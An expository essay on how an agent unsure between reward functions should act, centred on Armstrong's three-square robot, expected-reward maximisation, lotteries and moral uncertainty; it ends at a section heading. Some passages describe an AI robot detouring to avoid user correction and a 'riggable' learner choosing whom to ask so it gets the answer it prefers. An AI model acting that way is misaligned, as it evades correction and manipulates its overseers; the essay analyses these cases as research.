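# Gains from compromise when one agent is unsure which reward function is right

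## One agent, several possible goals

An agent that is unsure which of several goals it should serve can pursue one of them, or it can act in a way that partly serves each. Several fields study when the second option is better, and by whose measure. Moral philosophers ask what a person torn between two moral theories should do. Computer scientists design machines with more than one objective. Bargaining theorists study how parties who want different things can all gain by conceding a little, and decision theorists supply most of the mathematics.

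In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a small example of the problem. A robot stands in a row of three squares, and each turn it can move one square or stay put. One possible reward function gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first being correct and 49.9% to the second, and it will learn nothing more about which is correct. If it maximizes expected reward, the usual rule in decision theory, it will go to the left square and stay there rather than divide its time between the two ends, even though the functions are almost equally likely to be correct.

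Each of the two rules is a reward function. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) define a reward function as one that assigns an expected immediate reward to every combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. Its score under a reward function is the sum of the rewards it collects. Researchers usually discount later rewards in endless tasks, but a plain sum is enough for a short run. Suppose the robot starts on the middle square and acts for ten turns, and each turn is scored by the square on which it ends. Five of its possible policies score as follows.

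| Policy | Score by the left-hand function | Score by the right-hand function |
|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 10 | 0 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 10 |
| Go left, cross once after five turns, stay right | 5 | 4 |
| Pace from end to end without stopping | 3 | 2 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 |

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue for keeping such scores separate instead of combining them into one number at the start. They imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. With a single score, the robot can explain only that swerving would have lowered its score by, say, 3.451 points. With separate scores, it can explain that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner can then dispute whether avoiding that risk was worth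 breaking the vase. But separate scores do not always rank two policies. In the table, going left scores higher than going right in one column and lower in the other, so the scores alone do not determine which is better.

Some choices can be settled without knowing which reward function is right. For example, crossing once scores higher than pacing in both columns. A change that is better by one reward function and worse by none is a Pareto improvement, and the Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that allow no Pareto improvement. Among deterministic policies, the first three in the table lie on the frontier and the last two do not. The frontier therefore rules out pacing and standing still, but it does not help anyone choose between going left, going right and crossing once.

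Crossing once is a compromise policy because it achieves some value under every reward function but maximises none of them. Pacing is also a compromise policy, but a bad one. The two reward functions are mutually exclusive, meaning that whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. The robot cannot stand on both end squares in the same turn, so to compromise it has to spend some turns earning reward under one function and some under the other.

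Another way to divide things is a lottery, a policy that picks at random, with stated chances, which other policy to follow. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), the agent draws once at the start and follows the chosen policy to the end, so the lottery's expected score is the average of the policies' scores, weighted by their chances. If the robot has a 70% chance of going left and a 30% chance of going right, its expected scores under the two reward functions are 7 and 3. The robot serves both reward functions on average, but only one of them on any single run.

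Whether that counts as sharing depends on the purpose. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who weighs speed against cost and comfort, and may care about the balance over many journeys or within each one. They also point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicines at random. Allowing lotteries adds to the achievable results, so a policy that was on the frontier without them can fall below it.

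A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a reward function being the right one, here 50.1% for one and 49.9% for the other. The expected reward of a policy is the sum of its scores under the reward functions, with each score multiplied by the credence in that function. For crossing once, that is 0.501 × 5 + 0.499 × 4 = 4.501. Expected-reward maximisation is the rule of choosing the policy with the highest expected reward. Moral philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. The sum makes sense only if a point from one reward function is worth as much as a point from the other. That is easy to grant for the robot, because both functions give 1 point a turn for standing on a square, but much harder to grant for two moral theories.

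### Three situations that look alike

A policy scores V₁ under one reward function and V₂ under another. The weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where the weights add up to one, appears in work on quite different problems. The weights mean different things in these problems, which is easy to miss when applying a conclusion from one to another.

For the three-square robot, the weights are credences, the probabilities it assigns to each reward function being right. Only one of the two is right, and points scored under the other are worth nothing. Any plan that divides the robot's time between them is therefore certain to waste some of it, though the robot has no way to determine which part. In philosophy, this situation arises as moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about the facts.

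Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what anyone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about everything else, not on her credences in moral principles. If they are right, doubts about morality give her no reason to compromise. The usual reply is that people cannot easily find out what the true principles are and have to decide somehow. That seems a fair reply to someone who wants guidance, but it does not show that people should decide by credence-weighted sums.

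In other cases the agent has several goals and knows that all of them count. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants to produce power, keep farmers supplied with water and avoid floods. Here the weights express importance, or how much one unit of each good adds to the total. The corresponding view in ethics is value pluralism, which holds that there are several values and that they do not reduce to one another or to a single higher value.

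The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports an argument by Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams that a person who has chosen correctly can still reasonably regret the option she gave up, because it was good in a way that the better option was not. The robot's case is different, because if it went left and then learned that the left-hand function was the correct one, it would have given up nothing of value on the right.

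The two situations can also occur together. Someone may be unsure whether to maximise total welfare or a weighted sum of welfare and beauty. The encyclopedia's entry on moral uncertainty notes that this person could also be described as certain that welfare has value and unsure only whether beauty does too. They would then have one secure goal and a possible second one, rather than two rival goals. Roijers and colleagues give a more practical example, a public transport system meant to keep both journey times and pollution low. Its planners can convert both into money, but the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. They know that both goals count, but they do not know the weights in advance.

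Finally, an agent may act for several people, whom Critch and Russell call its principals. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The weights now express how much priority the robot gives to each person. Unlike reward functions, people have beliefs, which can conflict, and they can refuse to take part in an agreement. In the example, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will turn out to be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Anyone who argues by treating an agent's possible goals as negotiators therefore needs to explain what replaces the ability to hold beliefs and the ability to refuse.

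It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has many goals or serves many people. Roijers and colleagues mention that a system's designer may be a committee or a legislature, whose members have different preferences and agendas. One could describe such a body as a single designer with goals that are hard to weigh, or as several principals who have to reach a deal.

### What "better" can mean

People who disagree about whether an uncertain agent should compromise may be using different standards. At least three are in use, and whether a compromise is better depends on the standard. For example, suppose we change the cake story so that the whole cake rightfully belongs to either Alice or Bob. The robot's task is to serve the owner, and it has 80% credence that the owner is Alice.

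One standard is the agent's own expected reward. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake, its expected reward is 0.8 × 30 = 24. If it cuts the cake in half, the owner gets 20 whoever the owner is, so the expected reward is 20, and the compromise is worse by this standard. The same standard can favor a compromise in other cases. In an example of Frank Jackson's, retold in the encyclopedia's entry on moral uncertainty, a physician named Jill has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. With utilities of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, drug A has an expected utility of 90, and B and C have 0 each. Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. She is uncertain about drugs rather than goals, but expected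 reward is calculated in the same way.

The second standard is what is better by each reward function's own measure, before anyone knows the credences. Philosophers call a judgement at that stage ex ante and one made afterwards ex post. Before the robot has looked into who owns the cake, Alice and Bob are equally likely to end up as the favourite. A policy of giving everything to the favourite offers each of them an even chance of a whole cake, which is worth 15 by their own measure. Cutting the cake in half offers each of them 20, so by this standard the compromise is better for both.

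The verdict has changed because the first standard counts only what the cake is worth to its owner, while the second counts what it is worth to both Alice and Bob, whoever owns it. The well-known ex ante Pareto principle supports the second standard. Under this principle, roughly, an option should be chosen if it gives every person better prospects, given what is still uncertain. But the principle is about people, and a person who misses out on a cake has lost something even if she had no right to it. It is less obvious that anything is lost when an agent neglects a reward function that was never the right one, so applying the principle to an agent's possible goals needs a separate argument.

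The third standard comes from bargaining. A policy meets it if every party is better off than at the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they strike no bargain. Bargaining solutions, which are rules for picking one outcome among those that all sides could accept, also start from the disagreement point. If nobody eats any cake until Alice and Bob agree, then half each is a gain of 20 for both, and giving Alice everything leaves Bob with no gain. If Alice already has the cake and keeps it unless they agree, then half each leaves her 10 worse off, so she has no reason to accept.

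The result therefore depends heavily on the fallback, and formal treatments do not always include one. MIRI, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI, lists this as a gap in one of Critch's results about such negotiations, which does not account for the possibility that the parties have different alternatives to an agreement. When the parties are real, one can investigate what would happen if talks failed. An agent that is unsure of its own goal holds no talks, so somebody has to stipulate the disagreement point, and that choice can determine the result. The robot's plan of crossing once is a gain of 5 by one function and 4 by the other if the disagreement point is standing still on the middle square. If the disagreement point is going left and staying there, the same plan is a loss of 5 by the left-hand function.

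## Why compromise gains nothing between exclusive goals with constant returns

For the three-square robot, no way of dividing its time has a higher expected reward than going left and staying there, because the reward functions are mutually exclusive and have constant returns. Constant returns means that each further turn on a square adds as much reward as the first.

Suppose for the moment that crossing from one end to the other takes no time. Let p be the robot's credence in the left-hand function, and let x be the share of its T turns that it spends on the left, with the rest on the right. It scores xT under the left-hand function and (1 − x)T under the right-hand one, so its expected reward is

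T[px + (1 − p)(1 − x)] = T[(1 − p) + (2p − 1)x].

The robot controls only x, and the expected reward is a straight line in x with slope T(2p − 1). A straight line that isn't level is highest at one end. If p is above one half, the line rises, so the best choice is x = 1, with every turn on the left. If p is below one half, the line falls, so the best choice is x = 0. If p is exactly one half, the line is level, and every split has the same expected reward, T/2.

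With p at 50.1% and 100 turns, the line rises only from 49.9 to 50.1, so an even split would lower the robot's expected reward by a tenth of a point. The robot should still spend every turn on one goal, but this makes very little difference to its expected reward when the credences are this close. If the two credences swapped, the robot would switch all its turns to the other goal and its score under the right-hand function would jump from 0 to 100, but the best available expected reward would still be 50.1.

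In Armstrong's example, though, crossing requires a turn on the middle square. The expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left, 0.499 on the right and 0 in the middle. No plan can therefore have an expected total above 50.1 over a hundred turns, and staying left reaches that total. Staying left is still best if later turns are discounted, because discounting shrinks the reward for a given turn by the same factor on every square.

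The table gives the figures for 100 turns, again starting from the middle square. The scores for the coin toss are averages over the coin's two outcomes.

| Policy | Left-hand score | Right-hand score | Expected reward at 50.1% credence in left | Expected reward at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 100 | 0 | 50.1 | 90 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 100 | 49.9 | 10 |
| 50 turns left, one crossing, 49 turns right | 50 | 49 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
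| Cycle left, centre, right, centre | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Toss a fair coin once, then go left or right and stay | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At a credence of 50.1%, crossing once is worth about 0.6 less than staying left. The turn spent in the middle accounts for 0.501 of that, and the 49 turns on the slightly less likely side account for only 0.098. At 90% the difference is 40.1, and the middle turn accounts for just 0.9 of it. Cycling does poorly at any credence because the robot spends half its turns in the middle, which leaves a quarter for each reward function. Even at exactly equal credences, when the robot has no reason to prefer one end, staying at either is worth 50 and crossing once is worth 49.5.

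Many people will feel that such a small difference in probability should not make one reward function irrelevant. Armstrong shares this feeling in *When Goodharting is optimal*, the post that introduced the robot. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) He still accepts the result, and attributes the discomfort to things we know about our real preferences that the example leaves out, such as diminishing returns. That seems right to me as a reading of the arithmetic, since no compromise can do better. Whether someone with the neglected goal could have accepted the policy beforehand is a separate question.

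### Lotteries

A lottery does no better than always going left. If the robot goes left with chance q and right with chance 1 − q, its expected reward is 50.1q + 49.9(1 − q). This is a weighted average of 50.1 and 49.9, so it cannot exceed 50.1. A lottery equals the best policy only when q is 1 or when the two policies tie.

Icard (2019) argues more generally in *Why Be Random?* that an agent who assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and values actions by their expected utility never strictly benefits from randomising. Icard does find cases where randomising helps, such as when an opponent will learn the player's strategy before moving, as in rock-paper-scissors, or when an agent has limited memory. Neither applies to the robot, because which reward function is right does not depend on how the robot chooses, and staying left requires no memory. So anyone who thinks the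 robot should toss a coin, perhaps because that seems fairer to the two goals, must be judging policies by something other than expected reward.

The coin toss does beat crossing once. Both score 50 on average under the left-hand function, but under the right-hand function the coin toss averages 50 and crossing once scores 49, because the robot spends a turn in the middle when it crosses. Crossing once is therefore no longer on the Pareto frontier when lotteries are allowed.

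The robot has to toss the coin once and keep to the result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can move left or right in a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking one direction and sticking with it, which is different from mixing the probabilities of the individual moves, where the agent chooses afresh at every step. If the three-square robot tossed a fair coin every turn, and stayed put whenever the coin sent it into a wall, it would spend about a third of its time in the middle, and its expected reward over 100 turns would be about 33 instead of 50.

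### Only the average reward matters

The robot's case is an instance of a more general fact. Let N(s) be the expected number of turns that a policy spends in state s, and let Rᵢ(s) be the reward that function i gives for a turn there. The policy's expected score under function i is the sum of Rᵢ(s)N(s) over all states. Weighting these scores by the credences pᵢ and regrouping the terms gives

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₛ Rᵢ(s)N(s) = Σₛ [Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ(s)] N(s).

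The bracket on the right is the credence-weighted average reward for state s. An agent that is unsure of its reward function should therefore act like an agent that is certain of the average one. For the robot, the average function gives 0.501 on the left, 0 in the middle and 0.499 on the right. A robot that was sure of those rewards would stay on the left, and this would not count as neglecting the right-hand square.

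*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for machines that infer a probability distribution over candidate reward functions from an expert's behaviour. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extended it to infinite sets of states and actions, provided the total reward is bounded.

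The result depends on the agent getting no further evidence about which function is right. With such evidence, its movements could depend on which function is right, so there would no longer be a single N(s) to factor out of the bracket. Suppose the robot spends its first turn on the left and is then told which function is right. If it is the left-hand one, the robot stays and scores 100. If not, it crosses and scores 98. Its expected reward is 0.501 × 100 + 0.499 × 98, or about 99, nearly double what it can get without the information.

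We can also see geometrically why the best policy lies at an extreme. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later turns discounted. In a finite problem, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners all correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so it always has a maximum at a corner. If the robot could cross instantly, its possible shares of time on the two end squares would form a triangle with corners at always left, always right and always in the middle.

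In general, a corner can be a compromise. If the row had a fourth square that gave some reward under both functions, staying there would be a deterministic policy and might have the highest expected reward. Mutual exclusivity rules out such squares. Constant returns are also needed. If the reward for a square fell with each visit, the state would have to include a count of past visits. Expected reward would still be linear in the visits to these more detailed states, but not in the share of time spent on each square.

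Skalse and colleagues use the same linearity to study when two reward functions conflict, meaning that they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if an agent can choose from all stochastic policies, any two reward functions conflict unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

One of their examples helps show why this is so strict. A household robot can clean any of three rooms. One reward function gives 1 for each room, and the other gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, the two functions never rank two options in opposite orders. But they can if the robot may also toss a fair coin between cleaning the attic and bedroom and cleaning only the attic. This lottery has an expected score of 1.5 under both functions. Cleaning the attic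 and the kitchen scores 2 under the first function and 1 under the second, so it ranks above the lottery under the first and below it under the second.

Skalse and colleagues stated a theorem that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has another that ranks the policies differently without conflicting with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, each reward function rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level, so two functions that are not level must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders. The splits between left and right that lose no turns form such a line. The robot's two functions rank these splits in opposite orders, because each turn moved from one square to the other adds 1 to one score and takes 1 from the other.

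These theorems show that two reward functions will almost always rank some pair of policies differently. A change that helps one need not harm the other. For example, the robot can improve both scores by crossing once instead of pacing.

### The likeliest goal and the highest expected reward

So far, maximising expected reward has meant maximising the most likely reward function. These rules differ in general, but Armstrong points out that they coincide here because the two reward functions are mutually exclusive and equally easy to maximise.

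Suppose the robot has three hypotheses about the reward function. One, with a credence of 40%, gives 1 for each turn spent on the left. The other two, with a credence of 30% each, both give 1 for each turn spent on the right, though they might differ about something that never comes up in this row of squares. If the robot follows the most likely function, it goes left and its expected reward over 100 turns is 40, compared with 60 if it goes right.

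Moral philosophers call the rule of following the likeliest theory My Favourite Theory, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object to it with a case that has the same numbers. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, and she gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the likeliest, so under the same rule she should not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism still permit it. Expected reward does not have this problem, because splitting a hypothesis into two that give the same rewards leaves the average unchanged.

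Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory, proposed counting two theories as one if a person is certain that they will never imply different choices in any situation she faces. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that people would still have only a tiny credence in even their favourite theory. For example, someone might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when doing so was wrong according to all 98 other theories. I think this reply succeeds, because small differences between theories are common and most of them will affect some possible choice.

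A repaired rule, which adds up the credences behind each option and chooses the option most likely to be right, makes the correct choice in the three-hypothesis case by sending the robot right. But it ignores how much reward is at stake under each hypothesis. If the left-hand function gave 2 points a turn instead of 1, going left would have an expected reward of 80 and going right would still have 60, assuming the points are comparable, yet the rule would still send the robot right.

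Gustafsson has since turned against My Favourite Theory, arguing in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the person has any credence. The repaired rule has the same problem.

Maximising the most likely reward function can be a workable shortcut, because Armstrong notes that the average of the candidate functions is often almost identical to it. The shortcut is less safe when the candidates differ widely. Ramachandran and Amir expect this to be typical when a machine infers rewards from behaviour, because the same behaviour can fit several quite different reward functions. In their experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, policies based on the average reward lost substantially less than those from an earlier algorithm. They show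 that the earlier algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most likely function when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The experiments are only suggestive evidence against choosing the most likely function, because the experts were not optimal and the two methods started from different assumptions about which rewards were probable.

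## Whether the losing goal would have agreed in advance

If the robot stays left for 100 turns, its score under the right-hand function is zero. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong nevertheless argues that this policy is optimal even by the right-hand function's own measure, as long as one applies the measure before anyone knows the credences. Armstrong imagines an agent that cares only about the right-hand function. Someone asks this agent whether a robot that is unsure between that function and another should maximise the likelier one. The agent should say yes, given four premises:

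- The two reward functions are mutually exclusive.
- They are equally easy to maximise, so 100 turns of effort are worth the same under either.
- Each function has an even chance of being the one with the higher credence.
- The robot will get no further evidence about which function is right.

On these premises, backing the likelier function gives the right-hand function an even chance of getting all 100 turns or none, for an expected score of 50. Cycling between the two ends would score only 25 by its measure. The imagined agent would therefore prefer backing the likelier function before the credences are known, and it objects only once it learns that the credence in its function is 49.9%.

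But cycling is a weak alternative to compare against. If the robot crossed only once and a coin decided which end came first, each function would score 49.5 on average. If crossing took no time, an even split would give each function 50 for certain, which equals the expected score from pursuing the more likely function. The premises therefore give the imagined agent no reason to object in advance to a winner-takes-all policy, or to prefer it to an even split with no crossing time.

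This argument also doesn't depend on the agent's credences. Armstrong notes that maximising the less likely function, or one chosen at random, is just as good ex ante as maximising the likelier one, because all three policies amount to choosing a function at random and maximising it. The argument therefore can't explain why an agent should follow its credences.

The tie depends on each function being equally likely to be the favourite. If the right-hand function had only a 30% chance, its expected score would be 30 under winner-takes-all and 50 under the even split. The tie would break in a similar way if one goal were easier to satisfy than the other, because maximising expected reward favours goals that yield more points per turn.

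### Credences that carry information

The case for backing the likelier function is stronger if the agent's credences are calibrated, so that functions given 70% credence, for example, are correct 70% of the time. The following calculation extends the argument and is not Armstrong's own. It assumes that the robot's credence p in the left-hand function is calibrated and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that crossing takes no time. It counts only the turns that go to the correct function.

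A robot that backs the likelier function serves the right one with probability p when p is above one half, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. On average, the right function's share of the turns is

∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4.

Under proportional sharing, the robot spends a share p of its turns on the left and 1 − p on the right. The right function's average share is then

∫₀¹ [p² + (1 − p)²] dp = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

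A fixed even split gives it 1/2 whatever the credences are.

| Policy | Average share for any given function | Average share for the right function |
|---|---|---|
| Back the likelier function | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share in proportion to credence | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Split evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Back one at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Back the less likely function | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The middle column is the same throughout because a function gains as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong. Under winner-takes-all, for example, the right-hand function gets an average of 75 of the 100 turns when it is correct and 25 when it is not. So the calculation should persuade the robot's designer, who wants whichever function is correct to be served, but not Armstrong's imagined agent, which wants turns on the right-hand square in every case and is still indifferent between all five policies.

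Psychologists study the comparison with proportional sharing in experiments on *probability matching*, in which people choose each option about as often as it wins. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy in human and non-human primates* gives the example of two buttons, one of which wins on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while matching wins only 58% (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

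Backing the likelier function gains less when the credences stay close to even, and at 50.1% it gains only a tenth of a turn in 100. Winner-takes-all also leaves the right function with nothing in a quarter of the cases in the calculation above, which is worse if the first few turns are worth more than later ones.

### When the right goal is penalised or missing

Armstrong thinks the even-chance premise usually fails in the cases people worry about, where a machine has to learn what humans want. The candidate reward functions tend to be too simple and leave out something important. A machine that favours simple hypotheses, explicitly or implicitly, will tend to give the right function a lower credence than unsuitable ones.

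*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how this can happen to a machine that infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she plans, so the machine has to infer the reward function together with a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour.

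Many pairs of planner and reward function fit everything she does. For example, the reward function might give zero for everything while the planner produces her actual behaviour regardless, or it might give 1 for whatever she does while the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate pairs like these are among the simplest that fit, and are simpler than a reasonable account of her aims and biases. Another pair, about as complex as the reasonable one, exactly reverses her reward function. More observation does not help, because all these pairs predict the same behaviour. The argument is only semi-formal, since complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, but it is a good reason to doubt that the right function has an even chance of being the favourite.

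Armstrong's preferred remedy is to make the right function more likely, and his second choice is to force the machine to be fairer between the candidates. The second remedy is of limited use when the two goals are exclusive and have constant returns. Suppose the robot considers the right function the more likely one in only 30% of cases. Over 100 turns, the right function gets an average of 30 turns if the robot pursues the function it considers more likely, 50 if it splits its turns evenly, and 70 if it pursues the less likely function. Anyone who knew about the bias should therefore correct the credences, or even reverse them, instead of splitting the turns. An even split makes more sense when nobody knows the direction of the bias, but it only limits the worst result and doesn't raise the average.

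Sharing does not help if the right function is missing from the list, because no rule for dividing turns gives a missing function any of its own. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give an example with a robot arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. A woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay further away from her. The robot's candidate objectives include distance from the table but not distance from people, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty does not prevent the mistake, because the robot weighs its hypotheses against each other without considering that all of them could be wrong.

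Bobu and colleagues propose checking how efficient each push is. A person who wanted the arm closer to the table could push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push is probably about something else, and the robot should learn little or nothing from it. In data from 12 people who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup, pushes scored significantly higher for efficiency when they concerned a feature in the robot's model. Low scores can be a sign that the model is missing a feature, but they don't identify which one.

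Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the right reward function will normally be missing from an agent's list, because human preferences are too complex to codify. They study agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable one brings about a catastrophe. Designing a score that avoids this would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. A credence-weighted average of several wrong functions is also a fixed score, so being unsure which of them is right does not by itself protect an agent from this result. If these conditions hold, how hard the agent optimises matters more than how it divides its efforts among the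 functions on its list.

### Waiting for an answer

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the remaining premise, that the robot can learn nothing more. In a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal*, Shah wrote that if an agent can gather information about the true reward function, it is almost always worse to optimise the likeliest function, or the expected reward, as a stand-in. Armstrong agreed that things go wrong if an agent in a learning process acts as if it were not. They do not disagree about the three-square robot, but Shah's point means that the example applies to far fewer cases.

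Suppose the robot can learn for certain which function is right, but only by waiting on the middle square. If the answer takes k turns to arrive, the robot can spend the remaining 100 − k turns on the correct square. Going left at once has an expected reward of 50.1, so waiting is better if the answer arrives within 49 turns. If the answer were correct only 80% of the time, the limit would be 37 turns. If the answer were certain but the robot had 90% credence in the left-hand function, going left at once would have an expected reward of 90, and the limit would be 9 turns. Information is therefore most valuable when the credences are nearly even, which is also when neglecting one of the goals seems hardest to justify.

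The robot gives up less reward by waiting if it does not have to stay in the middle. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a *delayed specification* game, in which an agent will learn the true reward function after a certain time, cannot learn anything about it sooner, and must decide what to do in the meantime. If the robot will learn the reward function after 49 turns wherever it stands, it should wait on the left. It then scores 100 if it can stay there and 50 if it has to cross, or about 75 on average, compared with 51 for waiting in the middle.

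Evidence often arrives gradually. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent that can move towards a known reward or towards one whose size it learns from noisy observations. They find that delay is often optimal when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting loses little reward. After j observations, one more observation raises the expected value of the better option by at most σ/√(2πj(j + 1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 10 points, a further observation is worth at most 2.8 points after the first and 0.4 points after the tenth. The agent should therefore commit at some point, even if still unsure. When some places offer clearer observations than others, the agent often does best to move towards those places before deciding.

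An agent that serves a person can also ask what that person wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than a set penalty for asking. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Language models played the users, so real people may respond differently. Asking first was often not worthwhile when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards.

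An agent that adopts the most likely reward function may avoid such corrections. An article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, describes a delivery robot that believes there is a 60% chance that a parcel should go to the user's home and a 40% chance that it should go to the office. The robot adopts the home-delivery function, and its route passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch. If they meet, the user may redirect it to the office. Delivering there is worth 1 if the office is right, but 0 under the function the robot has adopted. The robot will therefore give up some reward to take a detour around the user, although meeting would raise the chance of a correct delivery from 60% to 100%. One solution is for the robot to maximise expected reward, judged by everything it will have learned, including from future feedback, so that it values the meeting correctly.

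Armstrong's ex ante argument works only if the agent cannot choose which answer it gets about the right reward function. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth only 1 by the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, and show that it can lead an agent to take actions certain to be worse by every reward function it is considering. Manipulation is ruled out altogether only if the answer depends on facts the agent does not control, as it would if both parents were going to say the same thing. In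 the rigged case, the doctor's function has no chance of being chosen, so the ex ante argument fails for that function.

### What agreement could mean

Armstrong writes that both reward functions endorse staying left. Reward functions cannot literally agree to a policy, so this means that an agent maximising either one would accept the rule that leads to staying left, given an even chance that its own function is the favourite. The even chance is stipulated, and the example does not include a time before the robot formed its credences.

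Economists have a similar device for choosing between societies, which Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces to William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's impartial observer compares societies without knowing which of their members he will be, and has an equal chance of being each one. He has to judge each life by the tastes of the person who lives it, not by his own. If he also follows the standard theory of choice under risk, he will rank societies by the average utility of their members. (Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a separate argument that does not rely on this kind of ignorance.)

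Here the two reward functions take the place of the members of society. An observer with an even chance of being judged by either values both staying left and a lossless even split at 50, so he has no preference between them. If his chances are 50.1% and 49.9%, he prefers to stay left, but then he is only maximising expected reward with the robot's credences, so imagining him adds no support for the policy.

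Equal chances are also easier to defend for people than for reward functions. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Harsanyi as holding that it would be irrational to weight people unevenly, but giving a reward function less weight because it is less likely to be right does not slight anybody. Even for people, Mongin objects to inferring equal chances from ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about his position need not think every position equally likely. In Mongin's version, observers use their own probabilities, so each may reach a different weighted sum. The same objection applies to Armstrong's even chance of being the favourite, and a machine's bias towards simple hypotheses is a specific reason to expect uneven chances.

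Sometimes, however, someone does have to choose a policy before the credences are known. Suppose a company must install the same rule in 1,000 robots, and each robot will later spend 100 turns on its own pair of mutually exclusive goals. If the robots' credences will be calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and moving between goals takes no time, pursuing whichever goal is more likely to be right gives an average total of 75,000 turns on the right goals, compared with 50,000 for splitting the turns evenly. About 250 robots will spend every turn on the wrong goal under the first rule, but the company can still prefer it for its higher total, without supposing that any reward function agreed to it.

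## When a middle course beats both extremes

The three-square robot gains nothing by compromising, but with fairly small changes to the example, a compromise has the highest expected reward. One change is to add a place where the robot gets reward under both reward functions. Another is to make each further turn on a square give less reward than the turn before. *When Goodharting is optimal* has an example of each.

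### Squares that pay under both functions

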